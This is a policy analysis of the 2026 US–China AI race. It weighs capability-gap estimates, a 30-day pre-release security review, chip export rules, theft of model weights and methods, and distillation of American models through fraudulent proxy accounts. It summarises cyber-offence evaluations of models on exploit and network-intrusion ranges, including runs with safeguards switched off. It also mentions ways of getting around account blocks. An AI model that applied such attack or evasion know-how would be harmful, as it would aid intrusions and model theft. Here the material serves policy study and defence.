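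Other estimates of the lag in general ability are a little longer. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that open models lagged closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025 and by four months between January and May 2026. It compared the 2026 gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by analysts at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, measured how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need for it. It estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

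China is further behind on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu), matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, found that the model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5 from June. It concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

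#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The American and British governments made their own comparison in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their testers gave Kimi K3 two kinds of task (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software Chrome uses to run the code in web pages. A model receives a known vulnerability and must turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the target to running arbitrary code on it. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. But K3 never reached the final stage, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

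The other was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |

The testers' written findings did not give the gap in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, read their results as showing K3 about six months behind on cyber ability. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall.

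The Last Ones allows a rough check. K3 completed 17 steps in July, fewer than the 22 Claude Mythos Preview averaged in April. If the two models had similar computing budgets, K3 was more than three months behind on this test.

K3's results are less certain than the other models'. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, as AISI later did for Zero Energy, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

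#### Why the estimates differ

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for CNAS, gives the widest range, putting Chinese systems roughly 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier over the previous two years.

| Source | Comparison | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | General | 64 days on 4 November, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, early 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
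| Mozilla | Open and closed models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CFR | Chinese and American models | General | 6–8 months |
| Remler | Chinese and American models over two years | General | 3–12 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and published questions can end up in its training data, so public tests probably understate how far behind open models are.

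Older tests also overstate how close Chinese models are to American ones. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 points on a composite measure by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By then OpenAI had moved on to o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and tests suited to the older generation could easily miss that advance.

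The measured length of America's lead also depends on what counts as a release. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public, so the lead is longer if the count includes restricted models.

Despite these complications, the first premise is sound, and America does not have plenty of time. Its general lead is perhaps two to four months on most public tests, and its cyber lead is four to seven months. The difference matters for a security review because holding back a model holds back everything it can do, so the delay uses up some of the shorter general lead. Reviewing the model for hacking ability gives warning before Chinese models can do the same, and the length of that warning depends on the longer cyber lead.

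### What a delay costs in days

Suppose first that each day of delay shortens the lead by one day. The table shows how much of the lead four delays would use up. Two of them happened: the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June and the 12 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview.

| Delay | 64-day lead | 93-day lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days (GPT-5.6) | 19% | 13% | 7% |
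| 19 days (Fable 5) | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 141% | 97% | 49% |

The speed-first side had a good case against the May draft. A ninety-day review would have used up almost all of the general lead in early December, and it would have exceeded the lead on the day Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights. A thirty-day review would use up a third of a three-month lead or a sixth of a six-month one, which is a real loss but would leave America ahead.

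The 30-day review delays add up across models only if reviewing one model also slows work on the next. Otherwise, each model comes out 30 days later than it would have, and a 93-day lead becomes a 63-day lead for every model.

Now suppose that some fraction *f* of each delay carries over into the development of the next model. With an initial lead of *L* days and a review of *d* days, the lead for the *n*th model is

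*L* − *d* − (*n* − 1)*fd*.

If a tenth of each delay carries over, the lead for the fourth model is 93 − 30 − 9 = 54 days. If the whole delay carries over, the lead is 93 − 30 − 90 = −27 days, and China is ahead. The second premise therefore depends less on how long the review takes than on whether developers can keep working during it.

### Why a day of review need not cost a day of lead

Developers can mostly keep working during a review. A company that has handed a model to the government still has its own copy, which its staff can use to write code, run experiments and train a successor. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ready by June. It released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, two months after the suspension of Fable 5 ended. The suspension may have delayed Fable 5.1, but it did not stop the work.

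Delaying a model's release for review probably slows work on the next model at least slightly. Sales help pay for the computing power that trains the next model, and customers find faults that a company's own testers miss. Staff who answer examiners' questions also have less time for research. Nobody has published an estimate of these effects for an American developer, although a few weeks of lost revenue would presumably matter more to a small company than to Google.

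Review can also run alongside a company's own preparations. If a developer needs three weeks to finish its safety tests and prepare for launch, a 30-day review that starts on the same day adds only nine days. The 2026 framework allows some overlap because the 30 days count back from a planned release to trusted partners. Officials reportedly want models close to their final form, which limits how early a review can usefully start. The June restrictions allowed hardly any overlap because the government imposed them on models that were already on sale or ready for launch. A predictable 30-day review could therefore delay a release by less than an improvised restriction of 12 or 19 days.

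Finally, a delay may slow Chinese developers too. Some of them train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, which requires access to those models. If a Chinese company relied entirely on those outputs, it could not start catching up until the model was released, so delaying the release would not change the lead. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, as McGuire told CFR, so a delay would slow these developers only partly. The effect would be smaller still if outsiders got access through one of the trusted partners.

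These points concern the lead in ability and don't answer Stratfor's worry about foreign sales, because customers get no benefit from a model that Anthropic's staff are using privately. But those customers had no equally good Chinese model to switch to during the 19 days without Fable 5. Even Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched two weeks after the suspension ended, only matched what closed models had achieved in April, by Raschka's count. The suspension may have done more lasting commercial damage by showing foreign buyers that an American model could disappear without warning.

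### Chips and the length of the lead

Review can change the lead by days or weeks. The supply of computing power probably has a much larger effect, because training a frontier model and running it for customers both take huge numbers of specialised chips. American companies design the best of these chips, and export controls restrict their sale to China.

The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American capacity would be more than ten times China's if China could not import advanced chips. Chinese executives feel the shortage of computing power, and Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

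The measured gap has not widened much, though. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability grew from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber ability shrank. One explanation is that Chinese developers have got around the shortage by distilling American models and using chips in other countries. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. A count of chips by country would not include those chips in China's total.

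The US government moved against this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times*, a Singapore newspaper, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres.

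A simple calculation shows how large that effect could be. A follower that is three months behind when it launches a major model falls one day further behind each day until its next launch. If it releases every six months, the gap grows from three months to nine and averages six. If it releases once a year, the gap grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. The longer interval alone adds three months to the average lead, three times what a 30-day review could subtract.

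That is probably the most the rule will achieve. The rule requires licences but does not cut off all access, and Moonshot's expectation comes from anonymous sources describing the worst case. Another Chinese developer could also release a strong model in between, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai face the same shortage. The rule is too recent to have affected any of the above estimates of the lead.

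Still, anyone who judges policy by its effect on the lead should probably worry more about chip sales to China than about a 30-day review. The speed-first camp is divided on those sales, and Sriram Krishnan, who measures the race by market share, defends them. Someone who shares his position can still object that review drives customers away from American companies, but cannot consistently object that it gives up a few weeks of lead.

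### Whether China would wait

China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer an AI product to the Chinese public, according to Remler. He considers the system an instrument of political control, not safety in the Western sense. That is a good reason not to rely on it to catch models dangerous to Americans, but waiting for approval still delays Chinese developers, whatever the officials are looking for.

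Moonshot has also shown some caution. When it announced K3.1 Pro, it said it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, which it promised by 4 November. Maier found this unusually frank for a model launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could yet check its figures. The 11 days between announcement and weights are little evidence of caution, since Moonshot had left the same interval with K3. The reduction also had limits, because K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

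So the claim that Chinese developers never hold anything back is too strong. But a narrower premise is true, and it is enough for the speed-first argument. No agreement obliges Chinese companies to wait while the American government examines a model, and a company that is behind has every reason to use that time to catch up.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Andreessen fears a world in which an authoritarian state controls the most powerful technology. Many people who favour review would agree that this would be worse than a wave of cyberattacks. But a review only changes the odds of each outcome. It makes authoritarian control slightly more likely and, if it works, makes a wave of cyberattacks somewhat less likely.

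Suppose a review lowers the chance of a serious attack by *q* and raises the chance of permanently losing the lead by *p*. If the attack would do harm *H* and losing the lead would do harm *V*, the review is worthwhile when *qH* is greater than *pV*. Even if losing the lead were ten times as bad as the attack, the review would be worthwhile as long as *q* was more than ten times *p*. The speed-first argument therefore depends on the size of *p* as well as *V*.

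Its supporters can argue that *p* is large if there is a point of no return. The first country to build AI that can greatly speed up AI research, for instance, might pull ahead so quickly that nobody could catch up. If the American lead at that moment were equally likely to be anything between zero and six months, a 30-day setback would put China first in about one case in six, a risk that few security benefits would justify.

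A 30-day review of finished models, however, would set development back by less than 30 days, because a company would use such an AI on its own research first and could keep doing so while the government examined the model for release. If a tenth of the delay carried over into development, the setback for one model would be three days, and the chance of that setback deciding the race would fall to about one in sixty. A compulsory pause in training would delay development directly, but Executive Order 14409 does not provide for one.

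The size of *q* is also uncertain. Models some way behind the frontier can already do harm. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. Reviewing an American model early could warn software makers about such attacks months before a downloadable model can produce them, but no one has yet published a good measurement of how much a review speeds up their fixes.

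Remler questions whether the lead offers much protection. He argues that a Chinese system that could run a cyberattack without human help would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. He still wants America to keep as large a lead as possible, and he recommends tighter export controls. But he thinks officials who watch only the size of the gap become complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks. In either case, he warns, they may not notice when a Chinese model gains a dangerous capability.

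## The view that security keeps America ahead

Some people who want America to beat China think security helps a country stay ahead. In Executive Order 14409, Trump promised a cybersecurity effort "that enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance". Jenny Marron, executive director of the think tank IAPS, also expected the order to help America keep leading.

Trump did not explain how security would keep America ahead, but others have made five arguments. They say that a country keeps its lead only if nobody can steal its models, that Chinese companies will fall behind if they cannot train on the outputs of American models, and that early access to new models lets defenders fix their systems first. They also say that customers prefer secure products, and that a government which understands AI will use it better. Testing models before release is central to some of these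 arguments but barely relevant to others.

### Protecting models from theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were giving away their advantage to the Chinese Communist Party. A lead of several months gives little advantage if Chinese intelligence can copy the newest model in a few days. Aschenbrenner also wanted a secure lead for safety reasons, because a country that is comfortably ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous.

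He accepted that strict security would slow research. If it slowed research by a tenth, a single company would hesitate to adopt it, since its American competitors might not do the same. But he thought the country would clearly do better working at nine-tenths speed with its secrets protected than at full speed with China copying everything.

Suppose America leads by 93 days, as it did by one measure in early December 2026, and China steals one American model in three on the day its developer finishes it. If China can run the stolen models at once, the average lead falls by 31 days. Ending the thefts would then gain America about as much time as abolishing a 30-day review of every model.

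How hard it would be to prevent the theft of AI models depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing employees to breaking into its suppliers. It also defines five security levels (SLs) by the attacker that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
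|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them and preparing for disloyal staff. No company could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND expected that doing so would take years and require government help.

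Defences have improved since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. This slows theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a thief who can send out one megabyte a second unnoticed needs more than 11 days to copy it. But Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim they would stop a determined intelligence agency.

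Attackers have improved too. RAND's security levels are based on the assumption that better-defended targets take more people and money to break into. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network at a median cost of $168, although it had a head start and faced no human defenders. If models can do the same on real networks, a criminal gang could attempt attacks that RAND expected only from states, and a laboratory that left its defenses unchanged would fall to a lower security level.

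The main weakness in the argument is that there is little public evidence that theft explains how China has kept up. In the best-known case, the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Successful theft may go undetected, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. Still, nobody can say how many days of America's lead better security would save.

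Testing a model before release does little to prevent theft. It can show how much harm a thief could do with the weights, which may lead the company to guard them better, but the test itself doesn't make them harder to steal. Delaying the release doesn't help much either, because the weights are already on the company's computers. Government testing adds a small risk because it gives more people access to the model. To limit that risk, the order calls for rules on cybersecurity and insider risk when agencies get access.

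The order has no equivalent measure for the laboratories themselves. In its opening, Trump made it American policy to protect "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The measures that follow concern government networks, critical infrastructure, software flaws and criminals who use AI to break into computers, and none requires or pays for better protection of model weights. Most of the order is about protecting other systems from AI, whereas the Congressional Research Service describes AI security as protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

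### Limiting distillation

Distillation lets a Chinese company copy some of an American model's abilities by training on its answers, without breaking into the developer's systems. American companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. They object to Chinese competitors doing it without permission, through fraudulent accounts.

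If American companies could stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, those developers would have to do more of the work themselves, and the American lead in the best models should grow. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that Chinese laboratories use distillation "to stay right on our heels" and to make up for their lack of computing power. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), describes the practice as freeloading on American investment.

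Anthropic has published the most figures. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the contents of a letter the company sent to senators in June. Anthropic's estimate of Alibaba's activity was much higher by September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

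| Date of accusation | Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | not given | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen laboratory | April–June | nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 |

The last two periods overlap, so their figures should not be added. Other companies have made similar accusations. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

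These numbers are small compared with all the text a developer uses to train a model. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens. Alibaba reported training its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, more than 200 times as many. But the copied answers could matter much more in the later stages of training, when a model learns from a smaller set of worked examples how to reason through a problem or complete a task.

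The US government took up the complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint cybersecurity advisory describes a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks the first. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this activity.

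The accused companies have said little in public. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper at the time, and the article instead quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

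China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory by calling the charges groundless, describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

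The ministry's point about the technique does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because a company can break its supplier's terms to use an ordinary method. A better objection is that American officials may be exaggerating how much China depends on distillation. The three agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. But a few months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports sanctions against the companies, conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Most of the evidence came from the American companies that said they were victims.

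Kimi K3 shows how hard this is to settle. American officials attributed its success partly to distillation. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) said there was no evidence for the charge and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can invent a better design and then train it on copied answers. Even Kratsios said the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

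The hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro offers some further evidence, because Moonshot probably developed much of it without direct copying. American developers train their public models to refuse most requests for attacks, so a distiller should find few good examples to copy. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges within six months of Mythos 5 appearing. Moonshot may still have copied general programming skill that carries over to hacking.

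Stopping distillation would also be difficult. The companies could check their customers more strictly, and in September 2025 Anthropic banned companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, but that does little against someone who hides behind a proxy. American developers could also warn each other about suspicious accounts, but Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that they share little because they fear breaking antitrust law. Federal regulators addressed the same worry about cybersecurity in 2014 by stating that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about attacks, and they could easily do the same for distillation.

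In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to punish companies that distil American models. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify them and let the president freeze their American assets. Sanctions could also hurt American businesses, including those with products built on Chinese open-weight models. And they might come too late to contain what a company has learned, because a Chinese laboratory that distils an American model and publishes its own weights passes on some of the benefit to all the others.

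A security review delays copying only until the model goes on sale. Restricting a model to trusted partners delays copying for longer, if the partners protect their accounts. Even the strongest models are vulnerable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

### Giving defenders a head start

The case for testing is much stronger when the aim is to repair weaknesses before an enemy finds them. A better model can find software flaws that people have missed for years. If America has that model first, its defenders can fix the flaws while China is still catching up. The country gets some protection out of its lead this way, though the lead does not get longer.

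The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to keep agencies and companies from searching for the same flaws, confirm which reported flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Sorting matters because a model that can find thousands of possible flaws may overwhelm a small software team with reports, many of them wrong or trivial.

In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing its unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, fixing a program's code can't correct them, and users have to switch to different methods.

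Both companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but they announced that the weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which officials had adopted in case quantum computers broke the older ones. Defenders could therefore switch to the newer standards, and both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

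This is close to the early warning that the White House had hoped for in 2025. The companies found the weaknesses in their own tests, the government learned of them, and the public got advice before anyone had reported an attack. The companies' statement supports testing before release and reporting the results, but it does not show that a government examination of a nearly finished model would have found anything more.

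The benefit also depends on how fast defenders can move. The American lead in hacking ability was roughly four to seven months. If a Chinese model could find the same weaknesses that long after the announcement, it would be between April and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch. A hospital or a small bank with old equipment may take years. Defenders could have more time than this estimate suggests, because the companies used unreleased models, or less, because the companies made the discoveries "in recent months" and have not given the dates. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses of this kind, which suggests that a third could too.

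If the weaknesses affect encryption, some harm may already be irreversible. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how to break the encryption. Switching quickly to a new encryption method protects future messages but not those already recorded.

Another problem is who learns of a flaw. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objected that knowledge of where cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. It also described two American notices of 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a serious weakness may take time to exploit, but the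 notices would have been little help to a company deciding how urgently to replace its systems.

The NSA also has mixed interests. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. In this case, the agency told people to switch. The argument for early access is sound only if officials usually choose to have flaws fixed, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

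The companies also justified their tests by citing the view of Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument against banning such tests, but it is less persuasive against delaying the release of a model that has just found something dangerous, because the developer can continue the research while withholding the model from the public.

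### Selling security abroad

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants security to help American companies win customers. At a Washington event covered by Cybersecurity Dive, he promised to ensure that people saw technical security as a fundamental part of expanding innovation quickly, not "as a barrier to that innovation". He wanted America to dominate in market share, with countries that side with neither Washington nor Beijing buying a "clean" American set of technologies, and he warned that cheap Chinese equipment comes with "a giant back-end bill".

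Cybersecurity Dive compared this with the contest over 5G mobile networks. American intelligence officials argued that the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE could plant backdoors for Beijing, and Western governments largely shunned both companies. If the same happened with AI, a reputation for security would be very valuable to American developers.

The 5G case supports this argument less than it seems to. Huawei lost business in the West mostly because governments restricted it, often under American pressure. Many mobile operators had been happy to buy its equipment, and it continued to sell well in countries whose governments did not object. The case shows that states can exclude a supplier on security grounds, but it is much weaker evidence of what customers choose when free to decide. The campaign against Huawei was also least successful in the unaligned countries that Cairncross hopes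 to persuade.

Open-weight models also differ from network equipment. A phone company depends on its supplier for years of repairs and updates, but a company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own computers, even offline, and send nothing to China. The model could still contain hidden flaws or political bias, but a buyer worried about data leaving the country may consider this safer than sending every question to an American company's servers.

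Chhabra drew a different lesson from 5G. He argued that China had used foreign technology to fill gaps in its supply chain until its companies, with the help of subsidies, could compete everywhere. He advised against selling China the chips and models it needs. This is unrelated to convincing customers that American products are safe. It would also benefit Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips.

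Security can attract buyers only if they have some way to judge it, and the classified American benchmark does not give them one. Developers cannot advertise scores they are not allowed to reveal, and a bank in Brazil has no reason to trust a secret American test of an American product. Published results, such as AISI's, would be more useful for sales, but a test of hacking ability can also make a model look dangerous. Most business customers care about more ordinary aspects of security, such as whether a model leaks their data, obeys instructions hidden in an email, or becomes unavailable for 19 days because of an export control.

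### Understanding what the models can do

The last of the five arguments is that testing is itself a source of strength. Three weeks before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the country that best understands frontier AI will probably be best placed to use it widely. Both are law professors who edit Lawfare, and they wrote for an administration that had long seen testing as an obstacle to progress.

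Supporters of this view argue that the armed forces and large companies will hesitate to use the most powerful models until they are confident that the models are reliable and controllable. They believe research on how models work and where they fail can provide that confidence, so a country that has done the research can put new models to use sooner and gain more from them.

Supporters of this view think the federal government spends too little on AI research. Citing CNAS, they say the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every federal dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which lends computing power to universities. A national commission had recommended $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026, but actual spending was about a tenth of that.

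Frazier and Rozenshtein also propose steps the president could take without new laws. One is to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to survey leading laboratories every three months about their most capable models, including those that only their own staff use. This would fill a large gap in the order's review, which applies when a company plans to share a model with others. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research might never submit it.

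The same law allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust suits. Frazier and Rozenshtein would use it to let laboratories agree on conditions under which none of them would release a dangerous model. That would reduce the pressure to release first, at least among American companies. It would also let the largest companies coordinate their releases, which antitrust law normally prevents, so the government would have to supervise the agreements closely.

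Their claim that understanding leads to adoption is plausible, but they offer no measured case in which testing increased a model's use. Companies may hold back for other reasons, such as cost, old software or staff who do not want to change how they work. Businesses also adopted chatbots quickly even though nobody fully understood them.

Understanding of AI models is also hard to keep within one country. If an American university publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, Chinese developers can read about it the next day. This may be good for everyone, since an unreliable Chinese system could harm Americans too, but it does little for American dominance. Practical experience stays at home, with officials who have tested many models, know which scores to distrust and can advise a general or a hospital director. Pre-release testing builds that experience, if the testers are allowed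 to share what they learn with the people who decide what to buy.

### Whether ideas need more protection than weights

Of the five arguments, those about theft and distillation bear most directly on the lead, and in December 2026 Anthropic published evidence about what is most worth stealing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had been the main source of growth in ability in recent years. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that on the same day Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually assumed.

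If better methods matter that much, stealing them could be worth more than stealing a model. Stolen weights give China one model, which will be out of date when the next American model appears, while a stolen method can improve every model China trains afterwards. Suppose America has seven times as much computing power as China, roughly its share of recent supply, and its methods are four times as efficient. Its effective advantage is 7 × 4 = 28. If China learns the methods, the advantage falls to seven and stays there until American researchers find something new.

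In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected leaked ideas to be the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Most of RAND's advice is about protecting model weights, and ideas need different protection. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte file of weights, but an important idea may fit on one page, or an engineer may remember it and take it to a new job.

Stolen ideas might help China less than this arithmetic implies, because many methods work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A country short of chips would gain less from such a method. But the biggest Chinese developers already train large models, so they would probably get most of the benefit.

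Some of the progress may also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were too small to show the benefit of methods that work only at large scale, so the result may understate the value of recipes. But the result suggests that a laboratory should guard how it selects and cleans its data at least as carefully as it guards its model designs.

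Computing power is still important. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. A year earlier, Chhabra testified that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor America could control. A Chinese laboratory with few chips can copy an idea it hears about, but it will test fewer of its own. Protecting ideas and restricting chips therefore each make the other harder to get around.

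Secrecy also hinders research, as Kaplan's article illustrates. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Pachocki suggested that laboratories could use such measures to set common limits, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Laboratories would struggle to agree on such limits if they kept their measurements secret. Kaplan noted that they rarely share this kind of data, and he published Anthropic's.

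Lawmakers need such information too, and had to guess where to set regulatory thresholds while laboratories kept it secret. McCandlish also said that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable ones, as Phoenix reported. Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point in California but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish admitted that publishing the company's figures would put it at some disadvantage against competitors.

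Independent examiners face the same obstacle. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which may be the most important thing to know about a race. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers", so readers had to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

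Laboratories therefore have good reason to guard their training methods, perhaps more closely than the weights of a model that will be obsolete in a few months. Weights still need strong protection while a model is new, since anyone with enough chips who steals them can use the model's hacking ability immediately. The case for hiding measurements such as loss curves or total training operations is much weaker, because they show competitors how far a laboratory has got, and perhaps which goals are worth pursuing, but not how to get there.

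## The view that racing makes both countries less safe

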